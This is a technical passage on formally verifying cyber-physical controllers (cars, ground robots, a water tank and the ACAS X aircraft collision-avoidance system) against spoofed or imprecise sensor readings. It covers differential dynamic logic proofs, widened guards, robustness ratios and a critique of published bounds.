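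Self-composition takes more effort than decomposition but can handle attacks whose effects persist. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two when an attack affects only one component of a large system. Self-composition would be used to show that the component's trusted outputs are unaffected, and the decomposition rules to extend that result to the whole system.

### Two logics that compare runs more freely

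Shared choices are too strict for the noisy speed sensors in the median vote. Suppose the true speed is 20 m/s, two sensors read 20.1, and the third reads 20.0, so the median is 20.1. If an attacker changes one of the higher readings to 9, the median drops to 20.0. With the same noise in both copies, the medians differ and self-composition fails, even though ordinary noise could also have produced a median of 20.0.

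Bohrer and Platzer (2018), in *A Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid-Dynamic Information Flow*, developed a logic that can state this kind of comparison directly. Their logic, dHL, extends dL with names for program states. They use it for a confidentiality property called nondeducibility:

`@i1⟨α⟩o1 ∧ R(i1, i2) → @i2⟨α⟩ ↓o2 R(o1, o2)`

The notation `@i1` evaluates a formula in the state `i1`, `↓o2` names the current state `o2`, and `R` means that two states look the same to an observer. So if the program can go from `i1` to `o1`, and `i2` looks like `i1`, then the program can also go from `i2` to some state that looks like `o1`. The second run may make different choices from the first. For sensor attacks, `R` would compare the high-integrity variables instead of the observable ones.

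Bohrer and Platzer's example is a small electricity grid in which two neighbouring transformers share power and store the surplus in batteries. In the original design, the power exchanged with the wider grid could reveal that a battery was full. This leak did not appear in an earlier model, which represented events but no physical quantities. Bohrer and Platzer proved that the leak exists, which a failed self-composition proof could not have established. They then allowed the controller to use the wider grid even when the battery had room, and proved the revised design secure.

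The dHL paper criticises self-composition because it enlarges the program to be verified. dHL formulas without placeholders for unspecified programs can be translated into dL, but the translation may increase a formula's length quadratically. The paper recommends proving information-flow properties directly in dHL, but leaves the implementation of dHL to future work. Amir-Mohammadian (2021) likewise describes implementing such flow analyses as still challenging. For the thermometer, self-composition has the advantage that KeYmaera X can already check the result.

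Equal timing is also the wrong requirement for some questions about crashes. Suppose two cars start from rest 1 m from a wall, one accelerating at 1 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s². The first hits the wall after 1.41 s at 1.41 m/s, and the second after 1 s at 2 m/s. Comparing their impact speeds means comparing the cars at the wall, which they reach at different times.

*Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) solves this by rescaling time for the second car. The right-hand sides of that car's differential equations are multiplied by `v₁/v₂`, the ratio of the two speeds. Both cars then pass every point at the same moment, so the usual methods for differential equations apply to the combined motion. The method works only while both cars are moving forwards.

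For constant accelerations, an automated search gave them the invariant

`a₁(v₂² - u₂²) = a₂(v₁² - u₁²)`

where `u₁` and `u₂` are the starting speeds. They report having no intuitive explanation for it, but one follows from the formula behind the stopping distance. Over a distance `x`, the square of a car's speed grows by `2ax`, so both sides equal `2a₁a₂x`.

Kolčák and colleagues built the new rule into an extension of KeYmaera X and used it on three examples of vehicles and moving objects. They were motivated partly by the claim that earlier emergency braking leads to a lower collision speed. This matters for spoofing because a false distance can delay braking, and a designer may want to know how much worse the crash becomes. However, their language has no arbitrary assignment, so it cannot express `v_s := *`, and none of their examples includes an attack. Xiang and colleagues add that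 the cabin-temperature comparison cannot be expressed directly in this language, because it needs some choices to be the same in both runs, but they see the two methods as complementary. A combination might handle delayed bus messages, since it could compare cars whose controllers no longer keep the same time.

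## Proving safety when the false reading is bounded

If a speed or distance reading is never wrong by more than a known amount, the controller can assume the worst error within that limit.

### Widening the guard

Let the speed reading of the one-obstacle car be wrong by up to `o` and the distance reading by up to `p`. If the controller reads `v_s` and `d_s`, the car's true speed is at most `v_s + o` and its true distance is at least `d_s - p`. Putting these values into the guard gives

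`2B(d_s - p) > (v_s + o)² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2(v_s + o)ε)`

With `A` = 2, `B` = 6, `ε` = 0.1, `o` = 1 m/s and `p` = 2 m, a car whose speed reading is 20 m/s needs a distance reading of 41.6 m before it may accelerate, compared with 36.0 m if both readings were exact. The distance error adds 2.0 m at any speed. The speed error adds the other 3.6 m, and this amount grows with speed, from 1.9 m at 10 m/s to 5.2 m at 30 m/s.

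The proof needs no new invariant. The right-hand side of the guard grows with speed, so whenever the widened guard holds for the readings, the original guard holds for the physical values. Every motion of the attacked car under the widened guard is therefore a possible motion of the car with honest sensors under the original guard, which the honest-sensor theorem already covers. For example, the car that crashed was 33.4 m from the obstacle when its sensor read 19 m/s. With `o` = 1, the widened guard uses 20 m/s instead and requires 36.0 m, so the car brakes.

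The attacker can still keep the car from accelerating when it would be safe to do so. At a true speed of 20 m/s, the minimum true distance at which the guard lets the car accelerate ranges from 36.0 m to 47.3 m, depending on which errors the attacker picks. The upper figure includes each error twice, because the attacker overstates the danger and the guard then adds its own allowance.

Whether a high or low reading is more dangerous depends on where it enters the guard. In the highway model, the danger comes from reading the follower's speed as too low or the leader's as too high. With the braking limits used earlier, two cars at 20 m/s needed a gap of 19.7 m. If each speed reading may be wrong by 1 m/s, the gap becomes 28.2 m, because the follower has to assume 21 m/s for itself and 19 m/s for the leader.

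A widened guard also completes the argument for three noisy speed sensors. If an attacker controls any one of them, the median is wrong by at most `r`, the noise of the honest sensors, so a guard widened by `o = r` is safe even when the attack is unbounded. The proof requires no assumed limit on the attack because the two honest sensors bound the error.

### Ground robots with imprecise sensors

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved that widened guards keep robots that steer safe when their sensors are imprecise. They were not studying attackers, but their model of an imprecise sensor is the same as the model of a bounded attack, so their theorems also cover spoofing within the same limits.

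The robot drives forwards along circular arcs in a plane. In each cycle it brakes, stays put if already at rest, or, if a guard holds, chooses a new arc and accelerates. Obstacles may change direction at any time and move at any speed up to `V`. The model has the controller consider an arbitrary obstacle rather than a list of them, so the proof has to work for every obstacle, including the nearest.

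Once obstacles can move, no controller can rule out every collision, because another vehicle can drive into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore distinguish several notions of safety. The distances below follow from the guards in their paper but do not appear in it. They assume a vehicle at 20 m/s with the usual `A` = 2, `ε` = 0.1 and guaranteed braking `b` = 6, and obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, need 1 s to react and can brake at 2 m/s².

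| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle. | They never move. | 36.0 |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving. | Their speed is at most `V`. | 42.9 |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops only where obstacles have room to avoid it. | Their braking and reaction time are known too. | 45.9 |
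| Passive orientation safety | It is passively safe towards obstacles it can see, and can stop within its field of view. | Their speed is at most `V`, and unseen ones keep clear. | 42.9 |

The static guard is the one-obstacle car's guard divided by `2B`. The guard for passive safety adds the distance an obstacle can cover while the robot reacts and stops. Passive safety still allows the robot to stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety forbids this, and proving it requires showing that the obstacle still has some way to stop in time.

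To passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues then add three kinds of error, each with its own guard and its own theorem. Here are the changes and what they cost in the same example:

| Error | Change to the guard | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 42.9 |
| Robot's position wrong by up to 2 m | add 2 m | 44.9 |
| Speed wrong by up to 1 m/s | use the reading plus 1 m/s | 46.8 |
| Engine and brakes deliver as little as 80% | replace `b` with `0.8b` | 53.1 |

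The loss of a fifth of the braking power restricts the robot far more than either sensor error does. In the third theorem, the loss can change in every cycle, so the guard has to allow for a robot that accelerates at full power on good ground and then brakes on a slippery patch.

Each of the three theorems covers only one kind of error, so none covers a guard with all three changes. Such a guard would require about 60 m and could probably be proved safe, since each change only replaces a value with its worst case. The position theorem also assumes that the obstacles' positions are known exactly and only the robot's own position is uncertain. An equal error in an obstacle's reported position would require the same 2 m, because the guard uses only the difference between the two positions.

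The weakest point against spoofing is in the speed model. The controller may hold the robot at rest if its speed is zero, but this test uses the true speed, which no controller can read. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should still know when it has stopped. That is reasonable for an imprecise sensor, but with a spoofed one it assumes a separate standstill detector that the attacker cannot tamper with. If the test used the reading instead, a robot moving at 1 m/s could receive a reading of 0. It would then set its acceleration to zero without checking any distance and coast into an obstacle half a metre ahead, even though braking would have stopped it within 9 cm.

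Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking the error bounds from a sensor's specification, such as the stated error of a GPS receiver, or from measurements. They note that if a bound holds only with some probability, safety is also only probabilistic. Under attack even that weaker guarantee is lost, because the specification describes how often a receiver is wrong by more than 2 m in normal operation, while a spoofer can make it wrong by 50 m every time.

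Some of the required distance comes from how the guards measure separation, not from the sensors. To keep the arithmetic manageable, these guards use the larger of the separations along the two coordinate axes. An obstacle on the diagonal must then be 60.7 m away instead of 42.9 m, which is a larger increase than any error in the table causes. Another model in the paper avoids much of this extra distance by checking how far the obstacle is from the planned arc, but the three models that include errors extend the coarser version.

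A robot that never moves would satisfy all these theorems, so the researchers also prove that their robot can reach a waypoint on a straight, empty lane. That proof uses the robot's true position and speed, so it does not establish that a robot with a widened guard and false readings can reach a waypoint. They did the proofs in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

### Safety as a distance

A proof with a widened guard shows only whether the car is safe for one chosen bound. It does not measure how close the car comes to the obstacle or how much of its safety margin an attack uses up. Xiang and colleagues propose two numbers to measure this in the paper that introduced the bounded attack.

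Forward safety is the shortest distance from a state the system can reach to a state that violates the postcondition. Backward safety is the shortest distance from a state that satisfies the precondition to a starting state from which the system can violate the postcondition. If the system is already unsafe, both values are negative, and the magnitude of each is how far the worst state lies inside the set it should avoid.

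The running example is a cooling system that starts at 100 degrees and must never exceed 105. The controller reads the temperature once a minute. If the reading is above 100 degrees, the controller switches the cooling on and the temperature falls by half a degree per minute. Otherwise, the temperature rises by one degree per minute. With accurate sensor readings, the system stays between 99.5 and 101 degrees, so its forward safety is 4 degrees.

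Now an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.3 degrees. When the true temperature is 100.3 degrees, the sensor may report 100.0, and the system warms for another minute. The temperature can reach at most 101.3 degrees, which lowers forward safety to 3.7. Xiang and colleagues define forward robustness as the ratio of forward safety under attack to forward safety without it, here 3.7 / 4 = 0.925. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce forward safety, and a negative ratio means it can make the system unsafe.

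Backward safety, by contrast, is 5 degrees with or without the attack, so the backward ratio is 1. In both cases, any starting temperature up to 105 degrees is safe because the controller cools from there, and the precondition allows starts only up to 100. This ratio offers little reassurance, because it stays at 1 for every offset up to 4 degrees, and with any larger offset the attacker can keep the cooling off until the temperature passes 105, even from a cold start. The forward ratio gives some warning because it falls steadily towards 0 over the same range.

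A system whose forward safety is exactly zero may be safe or unsafe. The honest system would be safe if its limit were "at most 101 degrees" but unsafe if it were "below 101 degrees". Forward safety is 0 in both cases, because the distance to the boundary is the same whether or not the boundary itself is allowed. For the same reason, the ratio is defined only for systems whose honest safety is greater than zero.

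Computing these numbers directly requires the exact set of reachable states under attack, which is often hard to obtain. Xiang and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the loss, the forward simulation distance. It is a number `d` such that every state reachable under attack lies within `d` of some state that the honest system can reach. The comparison uses only the variables in the postcondition. If the honest system has forward safety `u`, the attacked one has at least `u - d`, and the ratio is at least

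`(u - d) / u`

For the cooling system, `d` is 0.3 degrees and the bound is exact. H-equivalence on the variables of the precondition and postcondition would make `d` zero, so the simulation distance can be seen as a graded version of the comparison used for the car with three speed sensors. A backward simulation distance also exists and compares dangerous starting states instead of reachable ones.

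### A padded car and a loose bound

The one-obstacle car with `A = B = ε = 1` has forward safety 0 even with honest sensors, since it may stop as close to the obstacle as it likes without touching it. To create a margin, Xiang and colleagues add 2 m/s to the speed reading in the guard:

`2d_s > (v_s + 2)² + 2(1 + 2(v_s + 2))`

This is the widened guard with `o` = 2 and `p` = 0. The padding alone is not enough, because the precondition still lets the car start with barely enough room to brake. With the precondition strengthened to `2d_p > (v_p + 2)²`, the honest car always stays more than 2 m from the obstacle, and its forward safety is 2.

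The attacker can shift the speed reading by up to 1 m/s. Xiang and colleagues describe the states that the attacked car can reach with the formula `2d_p > (v_p + 1)²`, which allows distances down to 0.5 m. That is 1.5 m closer than the car can get without the attack, so the simulation distance is 1.5 and the guaranteed ratio is (2 - 1.5) / 2 = 0.25. They conclude that the attack reduces the car's forward safety by at most 75%.

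A hand calculation, not in the paper, shows that this attack does not reduce the smallest possible distance between the car and the obstacle. The worst case is a car at rest whose sensor reports -1 m/s. The guard adds 2 to the reading and requires just over 3.5 m. The car accelerates for a second, covering half a metre and reaching 1 m/s, then brakes over another half metre. It stops a little more than 2.5 m from the obstacle. A car that is already moving when it wrongly accelerates stops farther away, because the padding adds more metres at higher speeds. The smallest distance under attack is still 2 m, because the precondition allows a car to start at rest just over 2 m from the obstacle.

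For any offset `o` up to 2 m/s, let `w = 2 - o` be the padding that is left after the attack. The same steps then give a smallest distance of

`min(2, (w² + 4w)/2)`

| Offset (m/s) | Padding left (m/s) | Smallest distance (m) | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strictly, the car can approach these limits but not reach them. The attack begins to matter at an offset of about 1.2 m/s, after which the margin disappears quickly. At 2 m/s the ratio is 0, and the definitions don't settle whether the car is safe. The argument for widened guards shows that the car never touches the obstacle at this offset, because the padding still covers all of it. With any larger offset, the car can touch the obstacle.

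The published bound of 0.25 is therefore sound but loose, and Xiang and colleagues say that their bounds need not be tight. It is loose because the formula for the attacked car includes states that no run of the attacked program reaches, such as a car at rest 0.6 m from the obstacle. Including these extra states is sound because it can only exaggerate the loss, but a designer who compared two controllers by such bounds could still choose the wrong one.

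The worst case also depends on a negative speed reading. If the controller replaced negative readings with zero, the smallest distance for an offset of 1.5 m/s would be about 1.9 m instead of 1.1 m, and the ratio would rise from 0.56 to 0.94. For an offset of 2 m/s, the ratio would stay at 0, but the worst case would become a car travelling at 2 m/s whose sensor reads zero.

The backward result has the same weakness. Here, Xiang and colleagues require the car to stay more than 0.5 m from the obstacle. They obtain a backward safety of √2 without the attack and guarantee a ratio of at least 0.29 with it. Their set of dangerous starting states under attack includes the car from the earlier crash example, at 10 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle. But even with a reading of 9 m/s, the padded guard requires 83.5 m, so this car can only brake, and it stops in time. An offset of 1 m/s adds no dangerous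 starting states, so the true ratio is again 1.

The figure √2 also mixes units. It is the distance between two states, a car at rest 2 m from the obstacle and a car 1 m away moving at 1 m/s, so its square adds one square metre to one (m/s)². Xiang and colleagues prefer a ratio to a difference because a ratio is the same in feet and in metres. This is true if the postcondition contains only distances. When a margin mixes distance and speed, switching the speed to km/h changes their relative weight and generally changes the ratio too. For the car, the forward figures are easier to interpret.

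### A missing variable in the printed formula

Xiang and colleagues express the simulation distance of 1.5 as a formula and report that KeYmaera X verifies it easily. With `fd_p` as the distance of the attacked car and `∃` for "there exists", the journal version prints

```
2d_p > (v_p + 1)² ∧ v_p ≥ 0 ∧ d_p = fd_p
  → ∃d_p (2d_p > (v_p + 2)² ∧ v_p ≥ 0 ∧ |d_p - fd_p| ≤ 1.5)
```

The printed formula uses the square root of a square in place of the absolute value. As printed, it is false. An attacked car with a speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 61 m satisfies the first line, because 122 is greater than 121. The second line requires an honest car within 1.5 m of that position. But only the distance can vary in the printed formula, so the honest car must also travel at 10 m/s. At that speed its distance must exceed 72 m, so no such car exists.

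The formula becomes true if the honest car's speed may also differ, which means writing `∃d_p ∃v_p`. The honest car can then be at rest anywhere beyond 2 m, and every attacked car is more than 0.5 m from the obstacle. This check was also done by hand. The corrected formula matches the definition, which compares the two systems only on the variables of the postcondition. It also matches the paper's general encoding and its backward formula, which both let all the variables vary. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, and the bound of 1.5 still holds.

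KeYmaera X checked little of this case study. Xiang and colleagues worked out the sets of reachable states for both cars in advance, and the prover confirmed only the arithmetic that compares them. It would not have caught a mistake in those sets, and if they had been too small, the resulting guarantee could have been false. The widened guard is the better method for this car because KeYmaera X can check its entire safety proof.

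### Proof rules and a water tank

To avoid computing the reachable states in advance, Xiang and colleagues write the comparison as a statement about the programs themselves:

`[attacked(P)]⟨P2⟩ φ`

Here `P2` is a copy of the honest program with renamed variables, and `φ` states how the two results relate, for instance that they differ by at most `d`. The formula means that for every run under attack there is some honest run for which `φ` holds. The honest run may make its own choices, as in dHL but not in self-composition, yet the formula is already part of ordinary dL. The paper adds rules, proved sound by hand, for splitting the formula along sequences, choices, loops and differential equations. One rule gives both motions the same duration, which makes the remaining claim easier to prove.

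They try the rules on a tank that holds 100 gallons of water and 50 lb of salt. The controller lets weaker brine flow through and dilute the contents while the salt reading is at least 25 lb, and stops the flow below that. The salt level must stay at or above 20 lb, and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 3 lb. The written proof compares the tank with and without the attack in two regions. Above 28 lb, even a false reading is at least 25 lb, so the two tanks behave identically. Between 25 and 28 lb, the attacker may stop the flow, but neither tank can leave the region, so their salt levels differ by less than 3 lb. This gives a forward simulation distance of 3 lb. The backward distance is 0, because a starting level is dangerous under attack only if it is also dangerous without the attack.

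The forward bound is loose here as well. Without the attack, the salt in the tank approaches 25 lb but never reaches it, so the forward safety is 5 lb and the rules guarantee a ratio of at least 0.4. A hand calculation shows that the tank passes through the same salt levels with and without the attack, from 50 lb down to just above 25 lb. The attacker can only stop the dilution early, so the actual ratio is 1.

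## Verifying aircraft collision avoidance and its trust in reported positions

An aircraft's collision avoidance system depends largely on what other aircraft transmit about themselves, whereas a car measures the distance to an obstacle with its own sensors. An attacker can therefore falsify the system's readings without touching the aircraft using it.

The system is a last resort for conflicts that pilots and air traffic controllers have missed. It uses transponder signals from nearby aircraft to estimate their positions and climb rates, and issues an advisory only if it predicts danger. An advisory instructs the pilot or autopilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, for example "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", but never to turn.

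The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing TCAS, the older system, in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Its successor, ACAS X, gives the same kind of advice but looks it up in a precomputed table. To build the table, the designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They assign a large penalty to a near collision, and also a small one to each alert because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. An optimisation program then calculates a score for every advisory in every sampled state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the sampled states, applies some extra rules, and issues the advisory with the best score.

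The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead proved which advisories are safe in which situations, without using the table, and then checked the table against the result.

### When an advisory is safe

The model contains two aircraft, the one that carries ACAS X and an intruder. The goal is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which they come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other (about 150 m and 30 m). For a head-on encounter, the model is essentially

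```
advise ≡ ?true ∪ ((w := 1 ∪ w := -1); v_lo := *; ?Safe)
fly    ≡ a := *;
         {r' = -r_v, h' = -v, v' = a & w·v ≥ w·v_lo ∨ w·a ≥ a_lo}
```

and the claim is that, if `Safe` holds for the first advisory,

`[(advise; fly)*] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100)`

Here `r` is the horizontal distance, `r_v` the constant closing speed, `h` the intruder's height above the aircraft, and `v` the aircraft's climb rate relative to the intruder. An advisory consists of a direction `w` (1 for up, -1 for down) and a target rate `v_lo`. The system may keep the old advisory or choose any new one that passes the test `Safe`.

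The domain of the differential equation requires the pilot to comply with the advisory. The aircraft must either have reached the target rate or be accelerating towards it at `a_lo` or more, where `a_lo` is typically a quarter of the gravitational acceleration `g`. The theorem does not cover flights in which the pilot ignores the advisory, because they violate the domain.

`Safe` works like the car's guard. For an upward advisory, it checks only the lowest path that complies with it, since every other compliant path lies above that one. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 ft below this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally.

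For example, two aircraft fly level towards each other, 16,000 ft apart, and close at 800 ft/s. They come within 500 ft horizontally after 19.4 s and pass after 20 s. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) needs 3.1 s to reach that rate and has climbed at least 446 ft after 19.4 s. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts less than 346 ft above the pilot's aircraft.

This calculation assumes an immediate reaction. The ACAS X designers allow five seconds for a first advisory, and a second model by Jeannin and colleagues covers such delays. During the delay the pilot may accelerate the wrong way, up to a stated limit. In the example, the lowest compliant path then depends heavily on that limit:

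| What the pilot does first | Height change after 20 s (ft) |
|---|---|
| Complies at once | +461 |
| Flies level for 5 s, then complies | +336 |
| Accelerates downwards at `g`/2 for 5 s, then complies | -518 |

Jeannin and colleagues concede that the worst case may be unrealistic, but it shows how much an assumption about the pilot can change the result even when no one has falsified a reading.

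The proofs also cover aircraft that do not meet head-on, as long as both fly straight when seen from above. For example, if the intruder would pass 300 ft to one side, the problem reduces to a head-on encounter with a horizontal limit of 400 ft instead of 500.

ACAS X designers found the first version of `Safe` too strict. It requires an advisory to remain safe if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X is designed to start with mild advice and strengthen it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues then defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. Their test follows the lowest and highest compliant paths up to the time of the next advisory. For an upward advisory, it then checks whether the strongest climb would be safe from the lowest path, or the strongest descent from the highest. They also proved this version in KeYmaera X.

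In earlier work on TCAS, Lygeros and Lynch proved by hand a minimum vertical separation for two aircraft that both carry the system, but they assumed that one would be told to climb and the other to descend. The ACAS X proofs derive which advisories are safe instead of assuming that the system picks compatible ones.

### What the comparison with the ACAS X table found

A counterexample is a sampled state in which the table's advisory fails the test although another advisory would pass. If none would pass, the state is unresolvable. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues made a first comparison in 2015, with head-on encounters and version 12 of the table. The later study used version 13, and its ranges come from 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration:

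| Table version and test | States checked | Counterexamples | Unresolvable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, safe | 4.46 million | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| 13, safe | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| 13, safeable | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

In the first comparison, about 1% of the states failed the test (the paper prints 1.2%, which doesn't match its counts). The share in the second comparison is unclear, because the study reports checking only states with no previous advisory. Based on the table's dimensions, there should be fewer than 20 billion of these, which is less than the number of counterexamples and unresolvable states combined. In the third comparison, at most 0.14% of the states are counterexamples.

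One counterexample appears in both studies. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. The intruder, 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft above it, is descending at 1,500 ft/min, and they close at 200 ft/s. The table's advice is "do not climb". From these values one can work out what happens to a pilot who responds at once:

| Time (s) | Horizontal distance (ft) | Intruder's height (ft) | Aircraft's height if it keeps climbing (ft) | Aircraft's height if it follows the advice (ft) |
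|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 350 | 330 | 68 |
| 17.5 | 500 | 163 | 578 | 68 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 660 | 68 |

The aircraft would pass 560 ft above the intruder without the advice, but only 32 ft from it when following the advice, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

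The full system resolved many of the "safe" counterexamples with later advisories, so the billions of counterexamples in the table are not all predicted collisions. The "safeable" counterexamples are more serious because a later advisory may come too late. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and coming down at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent advisory that ACAS X can issue afterwards is 2,500 ft/min, which is too slow to get away, whereas telling the pilot not to descend and then to climb would have worked. Even a safeable counterexample does not prove that a collision will happen, because the test is stricter than necessary in some situations.

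Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of ACAS X, not a verification. It covers the sampled states but not the interpolated values between them, and the versions they tested were still under development. It also assumes an observer who knows the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft, so its counterexamples are failures that occur with perfect data. ACAS X allows for uncertainty in its estimates, but the comparison leaves this out, and they list sensor uncertainty as future work.

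### An intruder that manoeuvres

In these models the intruder never changes course or climb rate. The pilot of a real intruder may react to the same danger, possibly by moving in the wrong direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this restriction by treating the encounter as a game.

They used differential game logic, an extension of dL in which two players resolve the choices in a program. The pilot chooses the aircraft's acceleration. The opponent chooses the intruder's acceleration, how long each stretch of flight lasts, and which advisory the pilot gets, provided it passes the test. The theorem is that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid a near mid-air collision whatever the opponent does. If the pilot could choose the advisory, they might pick the best one, and the theorem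 would not cover the others.

Let `c` be the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration. The pilot doesn't know the intruder's current acceleration because ACAS X tracks position and velocity but not acceleration. In the simplest game with vertical manoeuvres, the winning strategy is to accelerate in the advised direction at `a_lo + c`. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at `c`, the aircraft's acceleration relative to it is still `a_lo`, so the earlier test `Safe` works unchanged.

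This theorem requires a more demanding manoeuvre. If `c` is `g`/4, the pilot must accelerate at `g`/2, twice the acceleration that ACAS X assumes. A pilot who used only `g`/4 might climb alongside the intruder without gaining any height on it. The earlier theorem covers every pilot who complies with the advisory, whereas this one shows only that a suitable choice exists. Taken literally, the simplest strategy also has the pilot keep accelerating at `c` after reaching the advised rate, which would add 9,660 ft/min to the climb rate in 20 s. More detailed models avoid this by letting the pilot choose again whenever the relative climb rate is about to leave its permitted range. Someone must notice when that is about to happen, which requires an accurate relative climb rate.

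Another game lets the intruder vary the closing speed `r_v` between 0 and a maximum `v_max`, but not turn back. The test must succeed for every constant speed in that range. This also accounts for changing speeds, because the distance the intruder has closed at any moment depends only on its average closing speed up to then.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved all seven of their models in KeYmaera X. The simplest proof has 163 steps and took 18 seconds to check, while the longest has 3,402 steps and took about half an hour. The most advanced model combines vertical manoeuvres with later advisories. They left horizontal manoeuvres with later advisories for future work.

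### Why an adversarial aircraft is not an adversarial sensor

The opponent in these games can fly its aircraft in any way within physical limits, but it cannot falsify the data about that aircraft, so it does not represent a spoofing attacker. If the intruder climbs, `h` changes and the system receives the new value. The intruder's hidden acceleration can affect its position only gradually, whereas a false altitude can jump by thousands of feet in one message even if the real aircraft has not moved.

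A false track might also move smoothly and respect every limit in the game. The winning strategy would then keep the aircraft safely away from the reported position, but the other aircraft could actually be anywhere.

All the models assume that the test receives true values:

| Model | What the intruder may do | What the controller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Models by Jeannin and colleagues | fly straight at constant speed and climb rate | both aircraft's exact positions and velocities |
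| Game with vertical manoeuvres | change its climb rate, with acceleration up to `c` | exact positions, relative climb rate and closing speed, and the limit `c` |
| Game with horizontal manoeuvres | vary the closing speed between 0 and `v_max` | exact positions and relative climb rate, and the limit `v_max` |
| Game with vertical manoeuvres and later advisories | change its climb rate, with acceleration up to `c` | the same as in the vertical game, and when the relative climb rate is about to leave its permitted range |

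The third row has one exception. The test for horizontal manoeuvres considers every closing speed up to `v_max` and so never uses the measured one, which means an attacker who falsifies only the closing speed cannot affect the advice. The theorem still holds as long as the true closing speed doesn't exceed `v_max`. Cleaveland and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their definition. The same reasoning applies to the intruder's acceleration in the vertical game, where the controller also prepares for every possible value.

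The drawback is that the aircraft must separate earlier. Suppose that, in the example with aircraft 16,000 ft apart, `v_max` is 2,200 ft/s. The intruder could then come within 500 ft horizontally after 7 s instead of 19.4 s. In 7 s, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min gains only 137 ft, so the advisory would pass only if the intruder started less than 37 ft above the aircraft, compared with 346 ft for a known speed of 800 ft/s.

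### What a false altitude does to the proof

To model an altitude attack, one can split `h` into a physical value `h_p` and a sensed value `h_s`, as in the car model. None of the proofs above includes this split, so the results below are hand calculations using the proofs' formulas.

If the attacker can set `h_s` to any number, the safety claim is false. In the example with aircraft 16,000 ft apart, suppose the intruder is 450 ft below but a false report places it 100 ft above. The two would pass safely without any advice, but the test permits an instruction to descend at 1,500 ft/min because that leads well away from the reported position. After 20 s the aircraft has descended 461 ft and is 11 ft from the real intruder.

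A better rule for choosing advisories can't solve this problem. Whatever the system does in response to a given set of reports, the aircraft will be at some altitude when the intruder passes, and the intruder might really be at that altitude. The car could always brake safely, whatever its distance sensor reported, but an aircraft cannot stop, and even flying level is dangerous if the intruder is at the same altitude.

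Suppose instead that the attack is bounded, so `h_s` differs from `h_p` by at most Δ. If the test requires a vertical separation of more than `100 + Δ` from the reported position, the aircraft will be more than 100 ft vertically from the real position. The existing theorem then covers every resulting flight, as with the car's widened guard.

With Δ = 200 ft, an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min passes the test only if the intruder appears less than 146 ft above the aircraft, compared with 346 ft before. The false report in the example was wrong by 550 ft, and the descent fails if the test allows for an error that large. To pass, the system would have had to order the descent about four seconds earlier, and the aircraft would then have flown 100 ft below the real intruder. Larger values of Δ lead to earlier and stronger advisories, and to more of the interruptions that ACAS X tries to avoid.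 Aircraft under air traffic control commonly cross with 1,000 ft between them, so a normal crossing would fail the test with Δ = 900 ft.

Enlarging the zone by Δ is enough only if the intruder's climb rate is still correct. A system that estimates the climb rate from successive altitude reports may get both wrong. If an attacker moves the altitude error from -50 ft to +50 ft over ten seconds, the altitude is never wrong by more than 50 ft, but the intruder appears to climb 10 ft/s faster than it really does. The prediction for 20 s ahead is then wrong by another 200 ft. If the climb rate may be wrong by up to `o`, the vertical separation required at time `t` becomes

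`100 + Δ + o·t`

With Δ = 50 ft and `o` = 10 ft/s, that is 350 ft after 20 s. The error in the climb rate accounts for most of the increase. Using the bounded definition therefore requires a limit on both errors. Δ must also cover any error in the aircraft's own altimeter, because `h` is the difference between two altitudes.

### Aircraft that do not exist

An attacker can also invent an aircraft by forging transponder messages or the ADS-B messages that aircraft use to broadcast their positions. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), a review focused on electric air taxis, lists such ghost aircraft among the threats to TCAS and ACAS X. ADS-B messages are unencrypted, and the survey mentions authentication only as an extension being explored. A real aircraft may also broadcast a wrong position if someone has spoofed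 its satellite navigation.

The effects listed in the survey include false or contradictory advisories, autopilots that oscillate in response, and pilots who lose trust in the system. An autopilot that follows every advisory will act on false ones, but a pilot who has seen several false alarms may hesitate over a real one.

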